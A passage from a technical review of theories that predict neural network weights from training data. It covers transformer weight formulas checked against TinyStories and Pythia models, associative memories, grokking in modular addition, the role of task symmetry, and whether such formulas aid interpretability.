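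The value matrix contains B̄ᵀ because the output matrix turns a word into the words that tend to follow it. To make "pond" more likely, the value matrix must therefore supply words that tend to come right before "pond". If "fish" appeared earlier in the text, Φ̄ᵀ maps it to words such as "pond", B̄ᵀ maps those to the words that tend to come right before them, and the output matrix maps the result to "pond" and words interchangeable with it. The combined effect of the value and output matrices is Φ̄ᵀΣ.

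The attention table Q̄ measures how useful each earlier word is for predicting the next word, given the current one. At each position in the training text, the calculation scores every word so far by how strongly Φ̄ᵀΣ links it to the word that came next. It subtracts the average score at that position, divides by the number of words so far, and assigns the result to the pair formed by the current word and the earlier one. Averaging over the whole text gives Q̄. If an earlier "fish" often helps predict the word after "the", the entry for "the" and "fish" is positive, and the model gives "fish" more attention when the current word is "the". A similar table, indexed by the distance between words instead of by word pair, gives the model's positional weights.

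### How far the guarantee reaches

For a model with L layers and texts of T tokens, the theorem requires

sη ≤ min(1/(12L), 5/(8√T)).

With three layers, 200 tokens and a step size of 0.005, the right-hand side is 1/36, so the guarantee covers five steps. At a step size of 0.05, it covers none. The theorem also allows random initial weights if they are extremely small. With these settings and a vocabulary of 3,000 words, their standard deviation can be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

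Even within the five steps, the theorem barely constrains attention. It bounds the total error in the attention matrix by 13s⁵η⁵T, or 0.000025, which is more than 1,000 times the coefficient of Q̄. A matrix of zeros would also satisfy that bound. The evidence that attention follows the formula therefore has to come from experiments.

The predictions also hardly change in so few steps. If a word pair makes up 1% of all pairs in the text, five steps raise the pair's score by about 0.00025 and the probability of its second word by about 0.025% of its old value. Im and colleagues acknowledge that these features change the model's text only slightly. They argue that the features matter as a starting point, because a model that already links "fish" with "pond" can build on that link when it learns to complete longer sentences.

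The derivation also relies on plain gradient descent. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the first step would change every weight by nearly the same amount, up or down, so the output matrix would contain only the signs of the entries in B̄ and lose the frequencies.

### The test on TinyStories

Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model without MLPs on 65,536 stories. The vocabulary was the 3,000 most common words, and each text was 200 tokens long. Each batch had 2,048 stories, so one pass through the data took 32 steps and all 100 passes took 3,200. They measured the cosine similarity between each weight matrix and its predicted leading term.

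At a step size of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 for any type of matrix. A second model with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces did about as well over ten passes. At a step size of 0.05, all similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. Two unrelated matrices of this size would have a similarity close to zero, so the formulas remain informative long after the guarantee no longer applies.

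The near-perfect scores at the small step size are less impressive than they look because they come from early in training. A run with steps one tenth the size needs about ten times as many to get equally far, so its 100 passes correspond to roughly the first ten passes of the faster run. The faster run was also not close to finished. Its loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35, which is equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words.

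Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a matrix, so it does not test the coefficients in the formulas. It is also most sensitive to the largest entries. If one word pair's entry is 100 times larger than another's, it counts 10,000 times as much, so a high score may mainly reflect common words.

In another experiment, Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the model with a loss of 5.35.

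| Matrix changed | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.35 |
| Attention, one layer | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| Value, one layer | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output | 8.29 |

Removing the predicted component from the output matrix made the model do worse than guessing all words with equal probability. Removing it from the value matrices also hurt predictions, but removing it from the attention matrices hardly did, so the attention formula describes weights that the model barely used. This fits the small coefficient of Q̄ and suggests that the model was still predicting mostly from the current word and a nearly even average of the earlier ones.

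### Comparing word similarities in Pythia

The second test used Pythia-1.4B, an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters and many released training checkpoints. Its weights cannot be compared with the tables entry by entry, because the rows and columns of its weight matrices don't correspond to words. Pythia represents each word by a learned list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, and the rows and columns correspond to positions in that list. Rotating all these lists, and the weights with them, would change the matrix entries without changing what the attention layers compute, much like the rotation R in the two-layer linear networks from the introduction.

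A table of similarities between words avoids both problems, because it has a row and a column for every token in any model and does not change under rotation. Im and colleagues fed each token into Pythia on its own and recorded the list of numbers representing it before and after every layer. For attention, they averaged the combined query and key weights over a layer's heads (units that each run their own attention). They used the recorded lists to convert this average into a table of token pairs, then compared the similarities between its rows with those between the rows of Q̄. For the value matrix, they compared similarities between the layer's outputs with similarities in Φ̄ᵀB̄ᵀ. They computed the theoretical tables from 100,000 web texts.

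Early in training, the outputs of every layer agreed strongly with the theory, and so did attention in every layer except the first. Later the model matched the tables less closely, starting with the earlier layers. Results from a second collection of web text were very similar. Individual heads differed, and among the three layers that Im and colleagues examined, heads in the middle one specialized fastest.

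Pythia has MLPs, which the theory omits. When Im and colleagues left out the MLP's contribution to a layer's output, the similarities changed noticeably only in the first layer. They hypothesize that the MLP may function much like the value matrix early in training.

This is weaker evidence than the test on TinyStories. Different weights can produce the same similarities, and a layer's output depends on everything before it, not just its own value matrix. Any reasonable model of English will also represent "happy" and "sad" similarly. A comparison with a simpler table, such as the word2vec targets earlier in the report, would show how much of the agreement is specific to these formulas. Pythia was also trained with Adam, so even a perfect match would not confirm the derivation.

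### Weights as associative memories

In a model with shorter word lists, an associative memory can play the role of the word-pair table. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write a weight matrix as

W = Σ αᵢⱼvⱼuᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ is the list of numbers for input word i and vⱼ is the one for output word j. If different words have nearly perpendicular lists of length 1, then vⱼᵀWuᵢ is close to αᵢⱼ, so the matrix can store a number for each pair and return it on request. Random lists work fairly well. With 128 numbers each, two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.09, which causes some interference between stored pairs.

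Bietti and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces exactly this form, plus a multiple of the starting weights, if the lists stay fixed and the matrix receives one word at a time. The proof merges the terms of the dual form by word pair. While training continues, the coefficients depend on the model's own predictions. Once the matrix has learned which word follows which, a simple solution is

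αᵢⱼ = log P(j | i),

where P(j | i) is the probability of j after i. Softmax turns these logarithms back into the correct probabilities.

To study more than fixed word pairs, Bietti and colleagues generated sequences of characters with the pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were always followed by a character chosen at random for that sequence. To predict that character, a model had to use what had followed the trigger earlier in the sequence. With fixed triggers, a two-layer transformer predicted these characters with over 99% accuracy and a one-layer transformer with about 55%.

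The two-layer model used an induction head, a circuit that researchers have also found in large language models. Attention in the first layer gives each character a record of the one before it. Attention in the second layer finds the position whose record matches the current character and copies the character stored there. Each weight matrix in this circuit is an associative memory. For example, the first attention matrix stores pairs of neighboring positions.

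The early formulas of Im and colleagues cannot describe an induction head, because their leading terms are the same in every layer and an induction head needs its two layers to do different things. That difference must come from the terms the formulas leave out.

Bietti and colleagues could follow the circuit's formation only in a simplified model. They froze the word lists and most of the value weights at random values, and trained two attention matrices, one output matrix and a feed-forward layer without an activation function. The model learned the ordinary character pairs first and the induction head later. Within the circuit, the output matrix had to learn its pairs before attention could learn anything, as in Im and colleagues' derivation. In an idealized version with unlimited data, three gradient steps, one per matrix taken in turn, are enough to form the circuit. Late in training,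 the output matrix and the feed-forward layer began to compete, and both moved away from the predicted memories.

Other researchers have applied the idea to whole transformers. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention as a short-term memory for the current text and the feed-forward layers as a long-term memory. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) describes a result that a shallow transformer can use both to store a number of facts nearly proportional to its parameter count. These accounts explain how weights could store associations and how many they could hold, but they don't generally predict the coefficients from a text.

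### Other simplified transformers

Each derivation gives up some realism to make the mathematics manageable. According to Im and colleagues, the 2023 analysis of one-layer transformers by Tian and colleagues leaves out the mask that hides later words, along with residual connections, positional information or both. A 2024 analysis by Nichani, Damian and Lee keeps all three but uses artificial sequences instead of natural text. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) includes MLP neurons and shows how their weights align with particular words, but the task is only to recognize when certain words occur together.

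In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study tasks that require looking something up in the current text, as an induction head does. Renaming the words consistently doesn't change these tasks, so training treats all words alike. Attention weights that start as a combination of a few basic matrices therefore remain a combination of those matrices throughout training by gradient descent. The basic matrices stand for operations such as "match the same word" and "move back one position". A two-layer model with one head per layer that looks up pairs of words has 4 basic matrices for attention in the first layer and 16 in the second. According to Musat and colleagues, the theory extends to models with feed-forward layers.

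They do not prove that weights starting elsewhere will approach such a combination, although this happened in their experiments. The symmetry is also a strong assumption, because in real text "fish" and "king" occur in different places, and the tables of Im and colleagues record those differences. One theory covers word meanings early in training and the other covers lookup circuits throughout training, but neither covers a language model that learns both.

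### After the first steps

Models that also train their word lists may first learn overall word frequencies, which are simpler than word pairs. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer transformer that starts from small weights. Its artificial text has one common word and many equally rare ones, and each word is either a repeat of the previous word or a random draw. The word lists first line up along a single direction, given by the word frequencies, while attention hardly changes. At this stage the model predicts the same frequencies whatever the input. Attention then grows rapidly and concentrates on the common word, but this changes the word lists in a way that weakens the concentration. Small differences among the rare words then open up a new direction, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports the same stages and cycles in experiments on Wikipedia text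 and TinyStories.

Larger models also seem to learn simple frequencies first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that in five training runs of a small GPT-2 model, the model's predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then word pairs, and so on up to sequences of at least five words. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), transformers trained on an artificial grammar likewise learn sequences of two and three words before the grammar's nested structure.

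The formula for a word pair changes as training goes on. Suppose "peanut" makes up 0.01% of a text with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, "butter" follows it 90% of the time, and only ten different words follow it at all. "The" makes up 5% of the text, "dog" follows it 1% of the time, and 1,500 different words follow it. The table compares the early formula of Im and colleagues, the logarithm of Bietti and colleagues, and a formula that Zhao and Thrampoulidis use for the end of very long training with almost no weight decay.

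| Quantity for the word pair | Stage | "peanut butter" | "the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the pair, centered | First steps | 0.00009 | 0.00048 |
| Logarithm of the probability | Pairs fully learned | −0.11 | −4.61 |
| Whether the pair ever occurs, centered | Very long training | 0.997 | 0.5 |

The early formula favors "the dog" because "the" is so common, and the other two favor "peanut butter". The formula in the last row depends only on whether a pair occurs, not how often. The scores grow without limit at that stage, so the formula predicts only their proportions. This formula also applies to whole passages, and the example treats a single word as the passage. No formula yet connects the three stages in a transformer trained on natural text.

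Word statistics learned early in training may still have lasting effects. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) examines errors that persist through the training of OPT, an open language model from Meta. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical and "Patrick is about to talk to" is not, but the word pairs in the second sentence are much more common, by a ratio of 649 to 1 in one count. The paper proposes that if such pairs mislead a model while it still predicts mainly from the previous word, it may never fully recover. This remains a hypothesis, which one could test by changing the pair frequencies in the training text and checking whether the same errors persist.

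## When does a weight formula reveal the algorithm a network runs?

Adding two numbers modulo a prime is a much smaller task than predicting text. Researchers have both a formula for the weights and a description of the algorithm that trained networks use for this task, so they can check how much the formula explains.

### Modular addition and grokking

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. For example, 3 + 4 gives 2 when p = 5. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and scores each possible answer c. Each number has its own input, which is 1 when that number occurs and 0 otherwise, so the inputs don't encode the fact that 4 comes after 3.

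For p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs of numbers. Researchers usually train on some of them and test on the rest. The network first fits all the training pairs but fails on nearly all the test pairs. Much later, test accuracy suddenly rises, often to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Power and colleagues discovered it in small transformers in 2022. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, reproduced it in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, using 49% of the pairs for training.

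### Gromov's formula

In this network, each hidden neuron adds a weight u(a) for the first number to a weight v(b) for the second and squares the sum. It multiplies the result by an output weight w(c) and adds the product to the score of answer c. Gromov's formula for the weights is

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ₁),

v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + φ₂),

w(c) = cos(2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂).

The whole number k is the neuron's frequency, the number of full waves its weights complete as a runs from 0 to p. The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves and can be random, but the output phase must be their sum.

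Write θ for 2πk/p. Squaring u + v gives u² + v² + 2uv, and a standard identity turns the cross term into

2uv = cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(θ(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Multiplying cos(θ(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) by w(c) gives

½cos(θ(a + b − c)) + ½cos(θ(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂).

The term ½cos(θ(a + b − c)) is the only one in the neuron's output that contains no phase, and the other terms largely cancel when summed over many neurons with different phases. Each frequency then contributes a multiple of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This cosine is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all others.

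For p = 5 there are two frequencies. The pair (3, 4) gives these scores:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone would give the right answer here, but for larger p a single frequency barely separates it from the runner-up. With p = 97, the gap is 0.002 for k = 1 alone and 48.5 for all 48 frequencies together.

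Random phases cancel only approximately. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) show in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that six neurons per frequency are enough for an exact result. One suitable choice sets φ₁ to 0°, 60°, 120° and so on up to 300°, and φ₂ to four times φ₁. For p = 5, the resulting 12-neuron network gives the pair (3, 4) a score of exactly 6 for the answer 2 and −1.5 for every other answer.

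The formula is explicit, since p determines the whole data set and the frequencies and phases are free choices. It is also short enough to work through by hand and see the algorithm. Gromov showed that these weights solve the task and then compared them with trained ones, but he did not derive the formula from the training process.

### How closely trained weights match

In Gromov's trained networks, the weights became periodic during grokking, and φ₁ + φ₂ minus the output phase clustered around zero. The weights matched the formula more closely with AdamW than with plain gradient descent, though some noise remained at the end of training. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs with random phases, because training can adjust the phases so that unwanted terms cancel better.

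He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 input pairs for p = 23. Every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. In the neurons they plotted, the fitted cosines were almost indistinguishable from the weights. The output phase was twice the input phase, as expected for a network that uses the same weights for both input numbers.

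Other ReLU networks fit the formula less exactly. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues trained one with p = 71 and ordinary weight decay. In a typical neuron, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power (squared amplitude).

Gromov's formula is for networks that square their sums, but he found by experiment that his weights also work with ReLU if the network is wider. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that they give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as neurons are added. They work because ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|) and the phases cancel the contribution of z, leaving |z|, which is symmetric around zero like z². He et al. confirmed this by replacing the activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% when |z| or z² replaced ReLU, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with z or z³.

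The formula also predicts false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b when both numbers share the same weights, because the phases then also drop out of part of u² and v². For the pair (3, 4) with p = 5, the scores are proportional to 1.5 for the correct answer, 0.25 for the false peaks at 1 and 3, and −1 for 0 and 4. The correct answer still has the highest score, and larger weights increase the network's confidence in it.

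### Clocks and pizzas

The algorithm was known before Gromov's formula. Nanda and Lieberum described it in August 2022 after reverse-engineering a one-layer transformer, and Nanda and colleagues published a detailed account in 2023. As Morwani and colleagues summarize it, the transformer represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations into a rotation by a + b, and scores each answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). It does this for several frequencies k, so that the scores of wrong answers tend to cancel. Gromov's formula leads to the same expression.

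*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls this algorithm the Clock and shows that similar transformers often learn a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network computes its answer from the midpoint of the two points on the circle. When the points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center, so its direction is hard to determine.

The network in He et al. has the same weakness, because its signal at each frequency contains the factor cos²(πk(a − b)/p). For p = 23 and k = 1, the signal falls to 0.5% of its maximum when a and b differ by 11, so the answer has to come from the other frequencies.

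The transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza* switched sharply between the two algorithms as their width and the strength of attention varied. Many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Both algorithms start by placing numbers on circles, so periodic input weights do not identify which one a network runs. To reveal the algorithm, a formula has to cover the later layers too, as Gromov's does for his two-layer network.

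The answer also depends on how detailed a description of the algorithm one wants. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In one Pizza network with p = 59, the neurons with frequency 15 have a wavelength of 59/15, or about 3.9, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each of these neurons therefore roughly detects a remainder after division by 4.

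### Why cosines have the largest margin

Many other weights would also give the right answer on every pair. Morwani and colleagues use the margin to explain the preference for cosines. For one pair, the margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest wrong score. A network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that the margin of the global optimum approaches the largest possible value as the penalty on the weights shrinks to zero.

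They first average the margin over all pairs and all wrong answers, so that each neuron's contribution can be calculated separately. It is proportional to

Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j),

where û(j) is the strength and phase of frequency j in the weights u, and likewise for v and w. Each term multiplies three strengths, which rewards concentration. If a neuron divides its weights evenly between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products together then reach only 71% of the original value. The best neuron therefore uses one frequency, and its phases must add up as in Gromov's formula.

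A network must also do well on its worst pair and against its strongest wrong answer, which requires all the frequencies. In the p = 5 table, each frequency alone gives some wrong answers a higher score than others, but the two together give every wrong answer −0.5. Morwani and colleagues prove that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin consists of single-frequency cosine neurons and uses every frequency at least once.

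The proof requires a squared activation and an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Under this penalty, a neuron has the same total penalty as two weaker copies that together produce the same output. Under ordinary weight decay, the total would be 26% higher for the two copies, which favors using fewer neurons. The theorem identifies the best solution, but it assumes training on all p² pairs, so it can't explain grokking, which requires unseen pairs.

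### How training finds them

Kunin and colleagues study training that starts from very small weights. At first each neuron hardly affects the output, and its weights turn toward the direction that best matches the remaining error. They prove that the best directions are single-frequency cosines with matching phases. Once a group of neurons has grown and fitted one frequency, that frequency disappears from the error and another group starts fitting the next.

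In an experiment with p = 20, each number was represented by a shifted copy of a wave pattern instead of a separate input, to make the order of learning visible. The pattern contained frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The deep linear networks described earlier similarly learn strong modes first. The analysis assumes that whole groups of neurons grow at once, and nobody has proved that it matches gradient flow exactly for this task.

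With a separate input for each number, all frequencies are equally strong in the data, so the starting weights decide which one each neuron learns. He and colleagues show that, while the weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently. Let α and β be the sizes of one frequency in the input and output weights, and let D be its phase mismatch. Then

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ·cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα²·cos D,

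while D moves toward zero. Growth depends on products of sizes, so a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies have no phase mismatch, α = √2·β at the start, and one is 10% larger than the other. By the time the larger one has grown 100-fold, the smaller one has grown only 10-fold. In principle, this lets one predict a neuron's frequency from its starting weights.

Both accounts assume training on every pair. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) also covers training on a sample of them. In this account, the output layer first memorizes the training pairs using the hidden layer's random responses. The remaining error signal then changes each hidden neuron's weights to increase an "energy" function, which measures how informative the neuron's responses are about the answers. For odd p and squared activations, every peak of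 this function is a single frequency if the data include all pairs.

Tian proves that a random sample of about p·log p of the p² pairs is enough to preserve these peaks. With much less data, the landscape can change so that its peaks correspond to memorized pairs. The required share of pairs is thus proportional to (log p)/p, and his experiments follow this curve closely. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, found that the share fell more slowly in their networks, from 33% at p = 47 to 20% at p = 211. Under Tian's rule, it would fall by a factor of about three over that range.

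The role of weight decay is less settled. In Tian's experiments with p = 71 and 40% of the pairs, the network grokked with weight decay but not without it. He and colleagues found that weight decay removed the weaker frequencies after memorization, which made the test loss fall sharply. Yet Gromov's network grokked without weight decay. Tian attributes this to a large initial learning rate, which can give the hidden layer enough useful signal early in training.

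### Symmetry matters more than a short rule

Modular addition has a symmetry. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the answer unchanged, and raising a alone by 1 raises the answer by 1. Cosines suit this symmetry because shifting a cosine's input changes only its phase. One formula can therefore describe the weights for every number, whereas a task without such a pattern might need a separate entry for each.

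Addition has a short description as well as this symmetry, but the short description alone does not seem to explain why the network can learn it. The rule a³ + ab² + b modulo 97 also fits on one line but lacks the symmetry, and Gromov's network never exceeded 1% test accuracy on it, even after training on 90% of the pairs.

Gu and colleagues did the reverse by randomly renaming the inputs and answers in the addition table for p = 97. One such table, written as a polynomial, has 9,118 terms and looks like noise, but renaming preserves the table's symmetry. All 30 networks trained on renamed tables grokked, with a median test accuracy of 100%. Another 24 networks were trained as controls on random Latin squares, tables in which every answer occurs once in each row and column. They fitted their training data but scored below 0.14% on unseen entries, which is worse than guessing.

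Renaming the numbers in a table can also make a formula hard to spot. The weights are still cosines, cos(2πk·r(a)/p + φ₁), where r(a) is the number that the label a stands for, but they would look random when plotted against a. Someone who didn't know about the renaming would have to find the right order of the labels to see the waves.

Multiplication modulo a prime is a natural example of renaming. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying 4 by 3 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3 modulo 4. The sum is 1, so the product is 2¹ = 2. Gromov's network learned multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights until *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended his solution to this case.

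Gu and colleagues also prove two results about large tables. For addition and every other finite commutative group, all solutions with the smallest weights predict nearly all unseen entries, whatever fixed share of the table is used for training. (A group is a set of elements, such as rotations, with a rule for combining any two, and it is commutative if the order doesn't matter.) For random Latin squares, any learner's chance of reaching a given accuracy on the unseen entries goes to zero as the table grows. The control networks therefore failed because their tables contained too little pattern to learn, not because of a weakness of neural networks.

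*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) provides further evidence for this. It tracked how far networks violated the symmetry of their task when doing modular arithmetic, completing distances on a graph and comparing items. The networks consistently reached perfect test accuracy once the violation fell below a rough threshold.

### Other groups and parities

For groups in general, irreducible representations replace the frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations.

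Morwani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each neuron in a network with the largest possible margin uses a single irreducible representation. Their theorem covers the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, and a network trained on that group approached the predicted margin. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training from random weights also leads each neuron toward a single irreducible representation.

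Parity is another symmetric task. The inputs are +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them. Flipping the signs of two relevant inputs never changes the label, and the irrelevant inputs don't matter at all. For two relevant inputs, two neurons with squared activations are enough:

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂.

Morwani and colleagues prove that weights with equal sizes on all relevant inputs and zeros elsewhere have the largest margin. The proof requires the activation to be the kth power when there are k relevant inputs, which partly builds the task into the network. The recursive feature machines of Boix-Adsera and colleagues also learned modular addition and parities.

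### Partly symmetric tasks and natural data

Most real tasks are neither perfectly symmetric nor random. Gu and colleagues studied cases in between using 64-by-64 tables, training six networks per table on about 30% of the entries.

| Rule behind the table | Median test accuracy | Runs at 99% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Adding six bits without carrying | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Addition modulo 64 | 94.9% | 3 of 6 |
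| Two separate additions modulo 8 | 94.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Rotations and reflections of a 32-sided polygon | 87.0% | 1 of 6 |
| Addition modulo 8 combined with a random Latin square | 23.1% | 1 of 6 |

The polygon's symmetries are not commutative, so the theorem about commutative groups does not cover them, yet networks learned most of that table too.

In another table, each answer had two parts, a bit that followed a simple rule and one of 32 symbols from a random Latin square. The networks learned only the symmetric part, the bit, which they got right more than 98% of the time. Their complete answers were no better than guesses.

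A network can learn a small random part of a table by repetition. When Gu and colleagues combined three rule-based bits with a random 8-by-8 table, median accuracy reached 98.5% after training on 40% of the full table's entries. Each of the 64 random entries occurs 64 times in the full table, so each appeared about 26 times in the training data. A formula for the network's weights could describe the rule-based bits in one line but would have to include all 64 random entries.

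Natural language is probably more like this mixture than like pure addition. Kunin and colleagues note that researchers have found similar periodic features in large language models doing arithmetic, where the data has the right symmetry. The earlier attribute model of word analogies also relies on a symmetry, since changing an attribute such as gender has the same effect on co-occurrence for many words. But most of what a text contains is closer to the random table. No general rule implies that "fish" often occurs near "pond", so a weight formula must take that fact from the word counts. The formula for word2vec fits on one line only because the symbol M* stands for a matrix of 100 million such entries.

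## Would a formula for the weights make a large model understandable?

For modular addition, researchers can explain why training leads to cosine weights, how those weights compute the sum, and which answer the network will give for a pair it has never seen. They have all three kinds of understanding only because the task is so small. In a large language model, a formula for the weights would mainly explain where they came from. People would still need other methods to follow the computation or predict how the model responds to new text.

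### Could a person carry out the computation?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, makes similar distinctions. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, which might, for example, be proven to always reach the same solution.

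Ridge regression has algorithmic transparency because its formula gives exactly one answer, but it can still lack the other two properties. The degree-five model of Boston house prices, for example, has too many parameters for anyone to work through. Lipton argues that a large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a single linear weight can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or immune deficiency.

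No formula for the weights will let a person work through a large language model's computation by hand. A model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications per token, which would take a person more than 30 years at one per second. Using the formula would add to this work, because the person would have to compute the weights first. By contrast, a person could work through the 12-neuron network for addition modulo 5 in an afternoon.

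Prediction is a less demanding goal, because a person may be able to predict a model's behavior without following every step of its computation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt. In one of their cases, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it could return numbers as high as 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the names misled the model meets their standard without referring to weights or training data.

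### A formula can be longer than the model

The early-training formulas of Im and colleagues use tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Pythia-1.4B, the model they compared with these tables, has 1.4 billion parameters, so a single table contains more numbers than the model it is supposed to explain.

Much of this length is redundant. A text of 100 million tokens contains fewer than 100 million neighboring pairs, so at least 96% of the entries in the pair table would be for pairs that never occur. Those entries depend only on the first word's frequency. The table can also be reduced to its leading directions, as word2vec does. With 200 directions, the summary has 20 million numbers, less than 1% of the original.

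These replies solve the storage problem better than the reading problem. Twenty million numbers are still too many to read, and in the word2vec experiment, even the hundredth direction matched no recognizable concept. A summary chosen to minimize squared error also tends to drop facts about rare words first, because they contribute little to the total error. Leaving out zeros shortens the table of earlier context words less, because every word in a passage pairs with all the words before it.

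A short formula isn't necessarily informative either. With fixed random seeds, the training program and its data already determine the weights, and the program may have only a few thousand lines. A formula improves on them only if people can reason with its parts, for example to see what would change if a certain kind of text were missing.

### Features without names

Pilanci's geometric formula has a different problem. In a network trained on handwritten digits, a neuron may measure an image's distance from a plane through hundreds of training images. We have no word for that distance, and looking at those images is unlikely to suggest one.

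With fewer and more meaningful inputs, such a distance can have a perfectly good name. Suppose a network assesses loan applicants by income and debt, and one of its neurons uses a training example with an income of 50 and a debt of 10. In one orientation, the neuron's output is proportional to

max(0, debt − 0.2 × income).

It measures how far an applicant's debt exceeds 20% of income, a rule a bank employee would recognize. The training example is an applicant whose debt is exactly 20% of income.

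The name comes from the inputs, which is why Lipton says a decomposable model needs inputs that are themselves interpretable. The inputs to a hidden layer of a language model are learned numbers without labels. Researchers could first convert them into named features and then look for planes through training points, but the exact theorem would then describe the best network for a different penalty. This is because its penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and that sum depends on the coordinates.

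### Many weights, one function

Many different sets of weights give the same function, so an explanation of one particular weight may describe only a chance result of the starting values. Comparing the similarities between words, rather than the weights themselves, avoids much of this problem.

This does not settle how to divide a matrix into meaningful parts. The two-by-two identity matrix, for instance, is both

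(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1)

and

½(1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1).

Nothing in the matrix favors either version. But if the layer only ever receives multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second is more useful because each input needs only one of the two parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses this kind of information to choose among decompositions. It requires each part of a matrix to correspond to a feature in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.

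For someone who only wants to predict outputs, none of this matters, since equivalent weights give the same predictions.

### Missing data and several stages of training

An explicit formula needs the training data, which developers of large models rarely publish. Pythia is an exception, and its public data and checkpoints are one reason researchers use it often.

Modern training also has several stages. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers depend on the model's current weights, so the data for this stage do not exist until training produces them. A formula for the final weights would need either a record of every answer and score or a way to predict them.

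The developer can keep such a record and could give auditors access to it. One can also treat each training stage separately, starting from the weights the previous stage produced. A linearized formula would be most likely to work for brief fine-tuning. Many developers also restrict fine-tuning to a low-rank change in each weight matrix. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, a change of rank 64 takes about one million numbers to describe, compared with 67 million for the full matrix.

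Even complete records might not contain an obvious cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a harmful tendency may come from extremely rare data, or from no specific data at all.

### What attribution graphs recover

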